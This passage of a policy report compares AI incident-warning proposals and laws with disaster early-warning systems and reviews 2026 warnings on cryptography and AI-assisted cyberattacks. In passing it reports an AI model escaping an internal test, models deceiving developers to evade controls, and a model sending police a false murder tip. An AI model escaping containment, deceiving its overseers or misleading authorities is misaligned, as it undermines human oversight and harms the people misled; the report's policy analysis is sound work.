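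To choose a threshold, planners need something to measure and a record of past disasters to test it on. PreventionWeb's *Anticipatory action for drought in Southern Madagascar* describes how planners there set a drought trigger by comparing forecasts with the damage from earlier droughts. Such records are often short. If severe droughts come one year in five, 30 years of data contain about six. A trigger that would have caught five of them might have a true success rate anywhere between 36% and almost 100%. Planners can revise a drought trigger after each season, but a new virus has no past outbreaks to test a threshold on, and thresholds for AI systems face the same difficulty.

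Release is not always automatic either. The drought trigger in southern Madagascar was met in July 2023, but a working group had to confirm it before help went out between late 2023 and mid-2024. That was still early for a drought that would reduce the following year's harvest. ReliefWeb's *Anticipatory Action* (2025) estimates that acting early in southern Africa's 2023–2024 drought had a net benefit of 30% over an ordinary response, although the document argues for expanding the approach.

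The sums are small compared with the need. Devex's *How humanitarian funding collapsed in 2025* gives total humanitarian funding for that year as $20.5 billion, so the $120 million released through triggers was about 0.6% of it. That share doubled from about 0.3% in 2024, mainly because other aid collapsed. Triggers released more money in 2023, at $198 million for 98 activations, according to PreventionWeb's *Anticipatory action in 2024*. The average activation has since shrunk from about $2 million to $0.8 million.

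El Niño tested the approach again in 2026. In July, the UN's relief chief, Fletcher (2026), said in *UN Relief Chief Calls for Early Action* that the UN was ready to pay out up to $100 million. *U.N. releases $50M as extreme El Niño threatens 50M with hunger* (Arete News, 2026) reported that in October, with two weeks left to prepare, the UN released $50 million, or one dollar for each of the 50 million people at risk of hunger.

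Money is only one of Seal and Bailey's five conditions. A rainfall trigger could have released funds in spring 2011, but it could not have reopened WFP's offices or protected aid workers from prosecution. War does not rule the method out, since ReliefWeb reports that almost 40% of activations in 2024 were in fragile or conflict-affected countries. But agencies there have to arrange access and legal protection before the forecast arrives, and Seal and Bailey expected donor governments to resist any reform that removed their control over such decisions.

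## Proposals and laws for AI warnings compared with the four elements

Lawmakers in China, the European Union and two US states have written rules for reporting AI incidents, and researchers have designed fuller warning systems that nobody has built. These laws and proposals set out who should warn whom, and how fast. It is too early to tell whether the recipients would act, because the designs are untested and the Western laws have applied for at most slightly over a year.

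### A clearinghouse for dangerous capabilities

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early and detailed design for AI warnings. It covers dual-use capabilities, which are things an AI model can do that seriously threaten public safety or security but may also be useful to defenders. Examples are helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control. The design is modelled on a custom in cybersecurity, where a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and allows time to fix it before publishing.

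The design has three roles. Finders notice a capability. They may be AI company staff, government testers, hired evaluators or independent researchers. A government office would act as coordinator, receiving their reports, sorting them and forwarding the important ones to defenders. As defenders, an AI company can restrict access to the model, a government can secure whatever the capability threatens, and firms that rent out computing power can tighten their security.

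*An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024) proposes placing the plan's coordinator in the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that administers export controls. The coordinator would have 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports, or roughly 7 to 67 per employee. Most reports would come from five to ten companies. A separate working group would respond to each type of threat, with the Energy Department, for example, leading on nuclear weapons. If a threat could kill hundreds or thousands of people, responsibility would pass to the President and the National Security Council.

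Almost all of the $8 million would pay for receiving and sorting reports rather than responding to them, whereas the UN's plan for natural hazards sets aside about a third of its money for response capacity. The proposal also depends on reliable tests, but O'Brien and colleagues list the lack of good evaluations as a gap and do not try to fill it. They warn that a vague definition of "dual-use" could lead companies to report everything to avoid liability, which would overwhelm the coordinator. Aid managers who received 100 messages a day before the Somali famine had much the same problem.

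The plan relied partly on a 2023 executive order that made companies report safety test results to the government. Kraprayoon and colleagues foresaw that the next administration might cancel the order, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Unlike a flood warning system, which exists to inform the public, the design does not include the general public among its recipients. It is meant to give defenders as much time as possible before anyone else learns of the capability, so its lead time ends when the public finds out.

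### A classified channel between companies and spies

By July 2026 the United States still had no such clearinghouse. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) called for an AI threat fusion centre after the government and the AI company Anthropic had improvised their handling of a dispute over a model's release. Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, wants a permanent body with secure buildings and computers, and staff with security clearances.

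Companies would report suspicious users, dangerous prompts and answers, and what their models can do, but withhold logs that identify ordinary users. Intelligence agencies would in turn tell the companies what hostile governments and groups are trying to achieve, so that the companies could test for the right dangers. The centre would also evaluate models in secret and pass on warnings in a crisis. Hersman would start with biological threats, because companies and government already share some information about cyberattacks but have no established channel for biology.

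The law discourages this kind of sharing. Under export-control rules, a company that passes on findings relevant to weapons may face civil or criminal penalties, so staying silent is safer. Antitrust law makes rivals wary of pooling information. Hersman proposes protecting companies from liability when they report in good faith, along with a firewall to stop regulators and police from using the reports to punish them. The firewall would encourage honesty, but it would also prevent a regulator from using a company's own report of a neglected danger to fine it.

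Few people would see the full warnings. Hersman expects the group of company staff cleared to read them to stay small and to consist of US citizens, with less secret versions for others. A hospital or a foreign health ministry would depend on somebody deciding to write a less secret version.

### When an incident should cross a border

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) addresses the narrower question of when an AI incident in one country should be escalated to others. It presents a flowchart of eight criteria. The first steps are to check whether AI helped cause the incident and whether an exclusion applies, such as one for military systems.

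Three kinds of event then lead straight to escalation, even if nobody has been harmed: a model helps someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, an outsider copies a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or the developer loses control of it. Similarly, the International Health Regulations require a government to notify WHO of even a single case of smallpox. For everything else, the flowchart's steps are to group incidents that share a cause, score the harm, and check whether it is spreading across borders, whether anyone can undo it, and whether a near miss has exposed a wider weakness. The possible outcomes are to escalate, send an alert, or discard.

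The team tried the flowchart on ten incidents, and it escalated five, produced alerts for two and discarded three. Grouping made a large difference. At its peak, one image generator produced about 6,700 sexualised pictures an hour of people who had not consented. The pictures fell below the threshold when assessed one at a time but exceeded it when assessed together. The exercise is good at finding awkward cases, but it doesn't give an error rate, because the same team wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and judged the results.

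Gomez and colleagues also found a weakness in existing laws, which mostly apply only after harm is confirmed. A developer may see its model help someone with a weapon but cannot see whether that person builds one. The police might find the weapon without knowing that the model helped. If the law requires a report only once someone connects the two, the report will come too late to be a warning.

Some AI harms are continuous. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. An alarm triggered by the existence of such harm would never stop, and people would soon ignore it. Gomez and colleagues suggest reporting unusual increases instead, as banks do with fraud losses. This requires a baseline and shared definitions, which don't exist yet because companies publish only occasional snapshots and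 define the harm differently.

### China's four phases

China has placed AI within its general emergency system. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that the country's Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, containment and rescue, and rebuilding. A national plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. That September, a national standards committee issued guidance that applies the four phases to generative AI, sorts incidents into ten types and four levels of severity, and recommends automatic monitoring of user inputs and model outputs.

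Zhang and colleagues would strengthen the first two phases by making developers adopt frontier safety policies. Under such a policy, a developer commits to testing its models for dangerous capabilities and applying stated safeguards when a model crosses a threshold. A voluntary Chinese framework from 2025 already has "yellow lines", which serve as early warnings, and "red lines", which mark unacceptable risk.

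The phases only partly overlap with the four elements. Monitoring and warning share a phase, recovery has its own, and no phase is devoted to making sure that people receive and understand a message. Zhang and colleagues say they care more about fire-resistant buildings than about fire escapes. They also note that Chinese rules mostly deal with harmful content and security rather than catastrophes, and cite a survey in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. China has the advantage of existing emergency laws and agencies to build on, although nobody has tried them on a severe AI emergency.

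### Duties to report

In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, takes effect in January 2027.

| Rule or pledge | What to report | How fast | To whom | What the recipient must do |
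|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Serious incidents | 15 days at most | National market surveillance authority | Take measures within seven days; inform the Commission at once |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | Serious incidents and possible remedies | Without undue delay | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The article sets no deadline for action |
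| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | State Office of Emergency Services; urgent cases to a suitable public authority | Review reports; the office may pass them on |
| Paris Call | Serious cyber and AI control incidents, and early signs of serious harm | No deadline | Governments and companies, among themselves | Nothing binding |

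Europe's rules are the most demanding. The first aim of the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) is an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns. Under the text in Better Regulation's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, a provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system probably caused an incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The European Commission's *Article 73* then gives the national authority seven days to take measures, and Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) adds that the authority must tell the Commission immediately. No other rule in the table sets a deadline for the recipient to act.

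However, the duty may have little effect yet. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) says that Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026. But the EU amended the Act in July, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the rules for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Until those dates, it is unclear which systems Article 73 could cover.

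The separate duty for the most capable general-purpose models is already in force. It requires reports to the AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. An EU code of practice, which developers may follow to show that they comply, sets a deadline of two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later. In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

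The Act's definition of a serious incident limits how early any of these warnings can come. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text, under which a system must have led to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations. These are incidents by the OECD's definitions, so the Act's definition does not cover an AI hazard that has not yet caused harm. If a faulty diagnostic tool injures a patient in one hospital, a report can still protect patients in the other 200 that use it, but reports are much less help against a catastrophe that happens once.

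The Act also excludes research and testing before a product goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions, but developers are most likely to discover a dangerous capability at this pre-market stage. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report an escape from one of its internal tests in July 2026, but similar events in future may not be reportable.

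Under California's law, too, most incidents must be reported only if they cause harm. The theft of a model's weights, for example, counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to harm such as death or injury. One exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around the controls on it, which counts even if no harm follows. The reports go to an office that already manages emergencies such as fires and earthquakes, but the law does not require that office to warn anyone.

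The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 covers earlier warning signs than either law. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) reproduces its text, in which signatories commit to early warning systems and call rapid alerts essential. They also recognise the value of sharing news of "material precursor signals of serious harm", which would cover hazards as well as incidents. But recognising the value of sharing this news is a weak promise, and the signatories agree only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperation would help.

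The Dutch government lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories of the Call. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), relaying a Canadian statement, lists six governments and ten companies and says that others can still sign. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), the French safety group CeSIA said the Call lacks teeth, and the Call's text supports that criticism with regard to warnings.

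### The thinnest element

| Proposal or law | Risk knowledge | Monitoring and forecasting | Dissemination and communication | Response capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearinghouse | Shared overview of dangerous capabilities | Tests by companies, government and outsiders | Private reports to defenders | Working groups, with almost no budget |
| Fusion centre | Intelligence on hostile users | Secret model evaluations | Two-way classified channel | Crisis exercises |
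| Escalation criteria | Categories and levels of harm | Triggers; grouping of related incidents | Alerts between countries | None |
| China's framework | Incident types and severity levels | Monitoring of inputs and outputs | Reports to authorities | General emergency system; providers' own plans |
| EU AI Act | Developers' risk assessments | Tracking of serious incidents | Reports to authorities | Seven-day duty to act, for high-risk systems |
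| SB 53 | Published safety frameworks | Developers' capability tests | Reports to the state | None beyond reviewing reports |
| Paris Call | Shared repository of evaluations | Common evaluation methods | Alerts between signatories | Means of shutting models down |

The proposals and laws cover response capacity least. The EU's seven-day duty is the only binding deadline for acting on a report, and it may not take effect for another year. It refers to measures in product safety law, such as a recall, which removes the product but doesn't help a hospital or water company withstand an attack already under way. SB 53 and the escalation criteria add no means of responding.

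Dissemination is weaker than it looks, because the reports all go from developers to officials, or between officials and companies. None of these texts assigns anyone to pass a warning on to the people and organisations that the hazard could hurt.

### Planning a response without a forecast

Mengesha and colleagues try to work out what governments would need in order to respond. They distrust plans based on the most likely threats. Influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not account for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19. Britain's national security assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, including many of the AI crises people worry about.

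Their method, capability-based planning, comes from defence and disaster management. Planners first list the jobs a government would have to do in a crisis, then count how many different crises would require each one.

1. The team wrote 28 scenarios in four classes: loss of control over an AI system, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. Within each class they varied three yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody intends the harm, to make the scenarios as different as possible.
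2. They listed 65 capabilities, each combining an action with a target. "Contain" plus "deployment", for example, means restricting a model that people are already using.
3. For each capability in each scenario, raters decide whether it would apply, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They then score its effectiveness and its side effects from one to three.
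4. A government picks a rule, such as choosing capabilities that help in many scenarios without backfiring, and reads off a list of priorities.

Only 13 of the 65 capabilities have ratings, at most two each, and the researchers supplied these themselves. They judged that 12 of the 13 would usually need preparation. Getting institutions to mobilise and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under most ranking rules. On these ratings, coordination is useful in nearly every scenario but seldom ends a crisis by itself. When the team counted only capabilities that could alter the course of a crisis, containing deployment ranked first, qualifying in 32% of scenarios (about nine of the 28), while mobilising institutions qualified in 4% (about one).

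In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute, so a single gap could make the whole response fail. This resembles the probability chain for a household. If a government had a 90% chance of having each of 12 essential capabilities ready, and the chances were independent, it would have a 28% chance of having them all ready (0.9¹²).

The researchers rightly call these results illustrative. Another team might write different scenarios or score them differently, and rating the 52 unrated capabilities could change the order. The method also assumes a generically competent government without checking what any real one can do, and it does not cover when to act. The finding that governments can't improvise most of these capabilities is the most believable, because the flood inquiries found the same of much simpler things, such as a duty roster.

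*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) suggests that AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies prepare by each filing a plan that states what they would do in a given scenario, at what threshold and with what resources. A public authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. An organisation might also post a bond and lose it if it failed to act. This is close to anticipatory action, but it adds penalties for failing to act, which donors did not face in Somalia. Mengesha expects resistance because a company pays the whole cost of its own preparations while everybody shares the benefit.

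### How well the model fits AI hazards

Weather services set their thresholds by testing them against past floods, but nobody has a series of past AI catastrophes to test against. If five models had crossed a danger threshold and no catastrophe had followed, that record would still be consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with any chance of catastrophe up to 45% per crossing. It would therefore be little help in predicting whether the next alarm will be false.

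The best reply to the objection is that researchers can experiment on an AI model, unlike a storm, by giving it a dangerous task and watching what it does. But such a test measures what the model can do, not whether or when anyone will use it for harm, so it is more like a flood map than a forecast. Frequent, smaller harms such as fraud do leave records, and cheap precautions can be worthwhile even when the probability of harm is very uncertain. The objection is therefore strongest against expensive measures that are triggered automatically.

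A second difficulty is that the developer both creates the hazard and sees it first. Gomez and colleagues find that developers hold nearly all the early information about most types of incident and have the least incentive to report it. Penalties add little incentive, since the maximum under SB 53 is $1 million, or 0.01% of a hypothetical $10 billion training budget.

The same conflict of interest arises with dams and nuclear plants, so governments send inspectors. For AI, the clearinghouse would accept reports from independent researchers, and the Paris Call promises confidential channels for whistleblowers. The EU's code states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Outsiders also sometimes see a danger first, as when intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors uncovered a Russian influence campaign that the AI companies' own data would not have revealed.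 These remedies work less well for a model that a company uses only internally, because outsiders may not know it exists.

Secrecy is a problem because people respond best to detailed warnings, but the details of an AI hazard may help an attacker. However, recipients usually need to know what to do more than how the attack works. A hospital, for example, can install an update by Friday without knowing the method. Secrecy causes more difficulty when the instruction is more disruptive. If officials tell the hospital to disconnect its records system for a weekend and will not say why, its managers will call others to check, as households do, and some will decide to wait. They are more likely to comply if they already trust the sender and agreed beforehand what a warning would contain. Secrecy is therefore a reason to involve recipients earlier, as advocates of the first mile already want.

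Switching off a dangerous model is better than warning people about it, where that works. Some would say that this option, which does not exist for cyclones, makes warning the wrong tool for AI. But in the Paris Call, developers commit to having ways of shutting down models "within their control", which excludes copies that can run on other people's machines once a developer publishes a model's weights or a thief copies them. A rival may also develop the same capability a few months later.

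Even a shutdown depends on a warning. An engineer who sees an alarming test result has to convince somebody with the authority to stop the model, and that person has to accept the consequences of stopping it. The last mile may then lie within a single building, but a warning can still be delayed there. Officials in Valencia also had a warning, and they took more than twelve hours to alert the public.

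For the public, the people-centred model fits some AI hazards much better than others. People cannot see the theft of an AI model coming as they can see a river rising, and a household that hears of the theft can do nothing useful about it. IFRC's view that it is unfair to warn people who cannot act would apply here. But a family can agree on a code word to guard against callers who imitate a relative's voice, and a shop can keep an offline copy of its accounts. If AI helped somebody release a disease, people would need the same advice as in any epidemic.

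Where households can do nothing, warnings should go to the institutions they depend on, such as hospitals, banks and water companies. A people-centred system would pay most attention to the weakest of these. A small water company with one part-time technician is like the family in the lowest lane, and it is a better test of the system than a bank with a security team on duty all night.

Unknown lead time is perhaps the hardest objection to answer. Madagascar's cyclone plan assumes 48 to 72 hours, but a dangerous AI capability could be misused a year after its discovery, or the misuse could already have begun. Fixed deadlines suit slow hazards, but an attack could spread in a week. Under Article 73, a provider could report on day 15 and the authority could act on day 22. If the water company then needed ten days to replace a vulnerable system, it would remain vulnerable until day 32.

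Unlike a forecaster, a developer can sometimes create lead time. It can hold back a model after a worrying test while defenders repair what the model could attack, and the clearinghouse proposal depends on such delays. The developer cannot know how long the delay will last, because a competitor may release something similar at any moment. But governments can find out how long the slowest important recipient needs. If the water company rehearses the replacement and cuts the time it takes from ten days to two, it gains eight days whatever the lead time is.

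## AI warnings given in 2026 and what recipients did with them

AI companies and governments issued several warnings about AI hazards in 2026, and the responses provide a first, rough test of the four-element model. The easiest case came in July. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's researchers used an AI model to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a method of signing digital documents and a candidate for a US standard. According to the news site PostQuantum.com, HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. No working system used HAWK yet, so nobody had to replace anything.

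### A warning about encryption already in use

The warning that followed in December concerned public-key cryptography, which people rely on every day. It lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open line, and lets a website prove that it is genuine. The two older families of methods, RSA and elliptic curves, depend on mathematical problems that ordinary computers solve very slowly. A large quantum computer could solve them quickly, so in 2024 the US standards institute, NIST, published replacements based on other problems. Engineers call these post-quantum standards, although they run on ordinary computers.

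In a joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods. They are also withholding the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders cannot work out how much earlier the government was warned than the public.

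The public learned of the problem in stages. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) covers the first announcements, which came from US agencies. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) covers the British response.

| Date | Source of the message | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November | Anthropic | Separate research slightly weakens the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards, with no practical break |
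| 2 December | US National Security Agency (NSA) | Operators of national security systems should switch to post-quantum cryptography faster, starting immediately |
| 2 December | NSA and two other US agencies | The discoveries pose no "immediate and widespread threat" |
| 3 December | UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | The discovery is new and valid, and affects algorithms in use; there is no immediate threat |
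| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI | Weaknesses found with AI do not affect the post-quantum standards |

The order of these messages made the warning hard to understand. On Monday people read that the new standards might be slightly weaker than experts had thought, and on Wednesday the NSA urged them to adopt those standards at once. Otto's report that day linked the NSA's advice to Anthropic's research from Monday. The NCSC explained on Thursday that the two were unrelated. Kobie (2026) complained in *Confused by warnings?* that US agencies could not agree on whether there was a threat. In its own statement of 2 December, the NCSC called for "urgent action" in the heading but recommended "a measured approach" for most users.

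These messages are easier to reconcile if lead time depends on how long a secret has to last. The NSA warned that adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. Suppose that an organisation needs M years to switch, that its data must stay secret for S years, and that an attack becomes practical in A years. Data sent just before the switch stays safe only if

M + S ≤ A

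A clinic that needs four years to switch and must keep records private for 20 is already too late unless a practical attack is at least 24 years away. A shop that sends login codes valid for ten minutes only has to switch before the attack arrives. "No immediate threat" is reasonable advice for the shop but not for the clinic, and neither knows when an attack will become practical. The companies point out that other laboratories are making progress, so the timing may depend on when a rival finds the same weaknesses.

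The NSA told operators to list the cryptography they use, modernise the systems that issue digital certificates, decide what to do about equipment that cannot take updates, and move to version 1.3 of TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. Operators could do all of this without knowing how the attack works, but secrecy made it harder to decide what to replace first. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes two informed opinions. Matthew Prince, who heads the internet company Cloudflare and had received a briefing, told people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, reasoning from the public statements, suspected the common 256-bit elliptic curves and thought RSA might serve as a stopgap. An organisation with limited staff would plan differently depending on which of them it believed.

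### Early responses and existing protection

Within days, a few recipients brought their plans forward. Cloudflare (2026) moved its deadline for a complete switch to post-quantum cryptography from 2029 to 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to take several more years, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*, in which Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Oracle joined these three companies, supports the government's call but sets no deadline. Within hours of the NSA's warning, the owners of four bitcoin wallets untouched for nearly 17 years moved 50 coins from each to more secure addresses. The timing suggests they were responding to the warning, but nobody has confirmed the motive.

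These early movers had unusual advantages. Anthropic and OpenAI had discovered the weaknesses, and Cloudflare had received a private briefing and spent almost a decade preparing for the switch. The NCSC, which had learned of the discovery through classified channels, left its timetable unchanged. British organisations still have until the end of 2030 to move their highest-priority systems, but the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, stressed that the deadline was not optional.

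It is too soon to see how ordinary organisations responded, but researchers had measured how far they had adopted post-quantum cryptography before the warning. *Measuring Post-Quantum TLS Deployment Across UK Internet Sectors* (Loizou and Ghadafi, 2026) tested the websites and mail servers of 4,665 British organisations on 30 June 2026. *Empirical Assessment of Post-Quantum Cryptography Adoption Status in TLS* (Haque, Vinberg and colleagues, 2026) scanned 10,000 internet addresses for each of seven services, including web, mail and remote access.

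| What was measured | Share with post-quantum key exchange | Source |
|---|---|---|
| UK internet traffic | About 70% | Whitehouse, quoted by Martin |
| Websites of UK organisations | 44.0% | Loizou and Ghadafi |
| Mail servers of UK organisations | 6.4% | Loizou and Ghadafi |
| Web servers at scanned addresses | 9.1% | Haque and colleagues |
| Remote desktop servers at scanned addresses | 0.01% | Haque and colleagues |

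The traffic figure is highest partly because a few large services, which switched early, carry most of the traffic. Many organisations also pay a company such as Cloudflare to relay traffic between visitors and their own server, which creates two connections to protect. Haque and colleagues report that 57.3% of human traffic to Cloudflare used post-quantum protection, while only 7.4% of the servers behind Cloudflare supported it. A visitor's data may therefore be better protected on the way to Cloudflare than from there to the organisation's server. Judging readiness by traffic alone would be much the same mistake as a government counting radio coverage as warnings received.

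Loizou and Ghadafi found that an organisation's hosting provider predicted its protection much better than its sector did. *Mind the Gap* (Wickramasinghe, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined a million domains worldwide and likewise attributed much of the progress to large providers. It found little connection between a country's official timetable and what its websites used. Many organisations therefore gained protection without hearing, understanding or believing any warning, because an engineer at their provider changed a setting for all of them.

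Whitehouse told the public that people with reputable services and automatic updates would get the improvement without doing anything. Flood warnings have no equivalent, because families must know about an evacuation to take part in it. For hazards that a provider can fix, an agency may protect more people by persuading ten companies than by writing to a million customers.

Providers cannot fix everything, however. In the scan by Haque and colleagues, 43% of successful connections did not support TLS 1.3, which post-quantum key exchange requires, so those servers need a more basic upgrade first. Kerner (2026), in *Post-quantum migration exposes what CIOs can’t see or change*, adds that vulnerable cryptography is often in old systems or in products that only the supplier can change. Adoption was close to zero in the legal, property, health care and utility sectors. Law firms and hospitals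 hold information that must stay secret for decades, so by the inequality above they should have been among the first to switch.

Even the protected websites have switched to post-quantum cryptography only for key exchange, which stops an eavesdropper from reading the traffic. They still prove their identity with older digital signatures. Loizou and Ghadafi found no post-quantum signatures on any certificate they examined. *Measurement Study of Post-Quantum Readiness of Internet* (2026) found none either, and explains that the companies that issue certificates and the browsers that check them are still developing support for such signatures. A website owner who followed the December warning in full could not complete the switch until that support was ready.

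Surveys of managers suggest less progress than the scans of British websites. *Enterprises Struggle to Prepare for AI and Quantum Threats, PwC Says* (Townsend, 2026) reports that only 21% of respondents to a survey by the consultancy PwC were putting quantum-resistant measures in place. *Nearly half of enterprises have no one leading PQC migration* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey by Axiad, a security company with a commercial interest in finding customers unprepared. The surveys and scans cover different organisations, and some managers may not know what their provider has already done.

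### Faster attacks on old weaknesses

The encryption warning concerned attacks that might come later, but warnings about AI-assisted hacking went from forecasts to reports of attacks under way. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, said AI would transform cyberattack and defence within months (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). On 27 August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, told hospitals, water plants and other organisations in an open letter that they had only months to prepare (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*).

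On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The June forecast therefore gave about three months' notice. Monitoring seems to have been slower. On 3 November officials had still not seen a rise in exploitation to match the growing number of software flaws that companies were finding. The two statements may not describe the same attacks, but if they do, the attacks had been increasing for about two months before the agency could tell.

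Figures from Japan show how quickly such a change can happen. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, or fewer than seven a day. AI seems to have played a part in many of them, but the count doesn't show how many, and one breach at a shared supplier can produce dozens of reports. On 5 December, according to Newsweek, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, so the warning reached some recipients after they had been attacked.

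In November, the NCSC advised that good basic security would still stop most attacks, because attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses. The attackers had adapted software that security teams use to test their own defences and combined it with cheap AI models. But on 1 December, after two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest test network built by the UK's AI Security Institute, the agency wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that AI progress changed the risk for every organisation. The IT firm KBY Technologies, in *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, summarises the advice as exposing fewer systems to the internet and installing security updates within hours.

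### Patching as a last mile

A software update warns the owner of a flaw, but repairs it only once installed. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days from an update's release to fix half of the serious flaws that attackers were known to use. Mass exploitation of such flaws typically appeared within five days. The 2025 edition examined firewalls and similar devices at the edge of a network, where the median time to fix a flaw was 32 days and owners fully fixed only 54% of the flaws during the year. These figures predate the attacks of autumn 2026, and organisations may have become faster since. But a typical owner would have to cut the delay from weeks to hours to follow the new advice.

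The small water company with one part-time technician shows why that is difficult. Suppose the technician works for four hours every Monday and Thursday. An urgent update released on Thursday evening has to wait until at least Monday morning, more than three days later. If the company has 20 machines and each takes half an hour to update and check, one round of updates takes ten hours, more than the technician works in a week.

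The rounds are also becoming more frequent or larger. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in November that the Linux project, whose software runs in much of the world's computing equipment, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in one month. One update can fix many flaws, so operators don't have to install a separate update for each, but someone still has to check that the pumps work afterwards.

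Automatic updates would be enough for the office computers. They are less suitable for pump controllers, which the company may have to stop for the update, and some old equipment can't be updated at all. Disconnecting those machines from the internet may be the only practical way to protect them. It is also the easiest part of the NCSC's advice for a small company to follow, because the technician can do it once, before any particular flaw comes to light.

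Cheap attacks also change the cost-loss calculation for small organisations. If the water company could avoid a $50,000 attack by paying a contractor $3,000 a year for prompt updates, paying would make sense when the yearly chance of such an attack is above 6%. When break-ins needed skilled people, attackers may have ignored a company this small, and a 2% risk would have justified waiting. If AI raises the risk to 10%, the company should pay. But it may not realise that its risk has changed, since general warnings seldom cover what has changed for organisations of its size.

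Woollacott (2026) reports in *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* that operators of critical infrastructure need to make more use of the help that already exists and to invest much more. As with the evacuation shelters that people avoided in Kenya, low use could mean that recipients have ignored the help or that it does not suit them. A survey of small operators could show which.

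### When the company is also the recipient

Some hazards arise inside the company that runs the model, so its own staff have to detect them and act. In July 2026, one of Anthropic's smaller models sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

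The police could easily have discarded the tip if somebody had told them it was false. It had gone to spam, so the delay probably did little harm, but a more convincing tip could have occupied detectives for weeks. The two-month delay was a failure of monitoring if Anthropic took most of that time to notice the tip, or of dissemination if it noticed early and said nothing. EU and Californian reporting duties would probably not have applied to such a minor incident.

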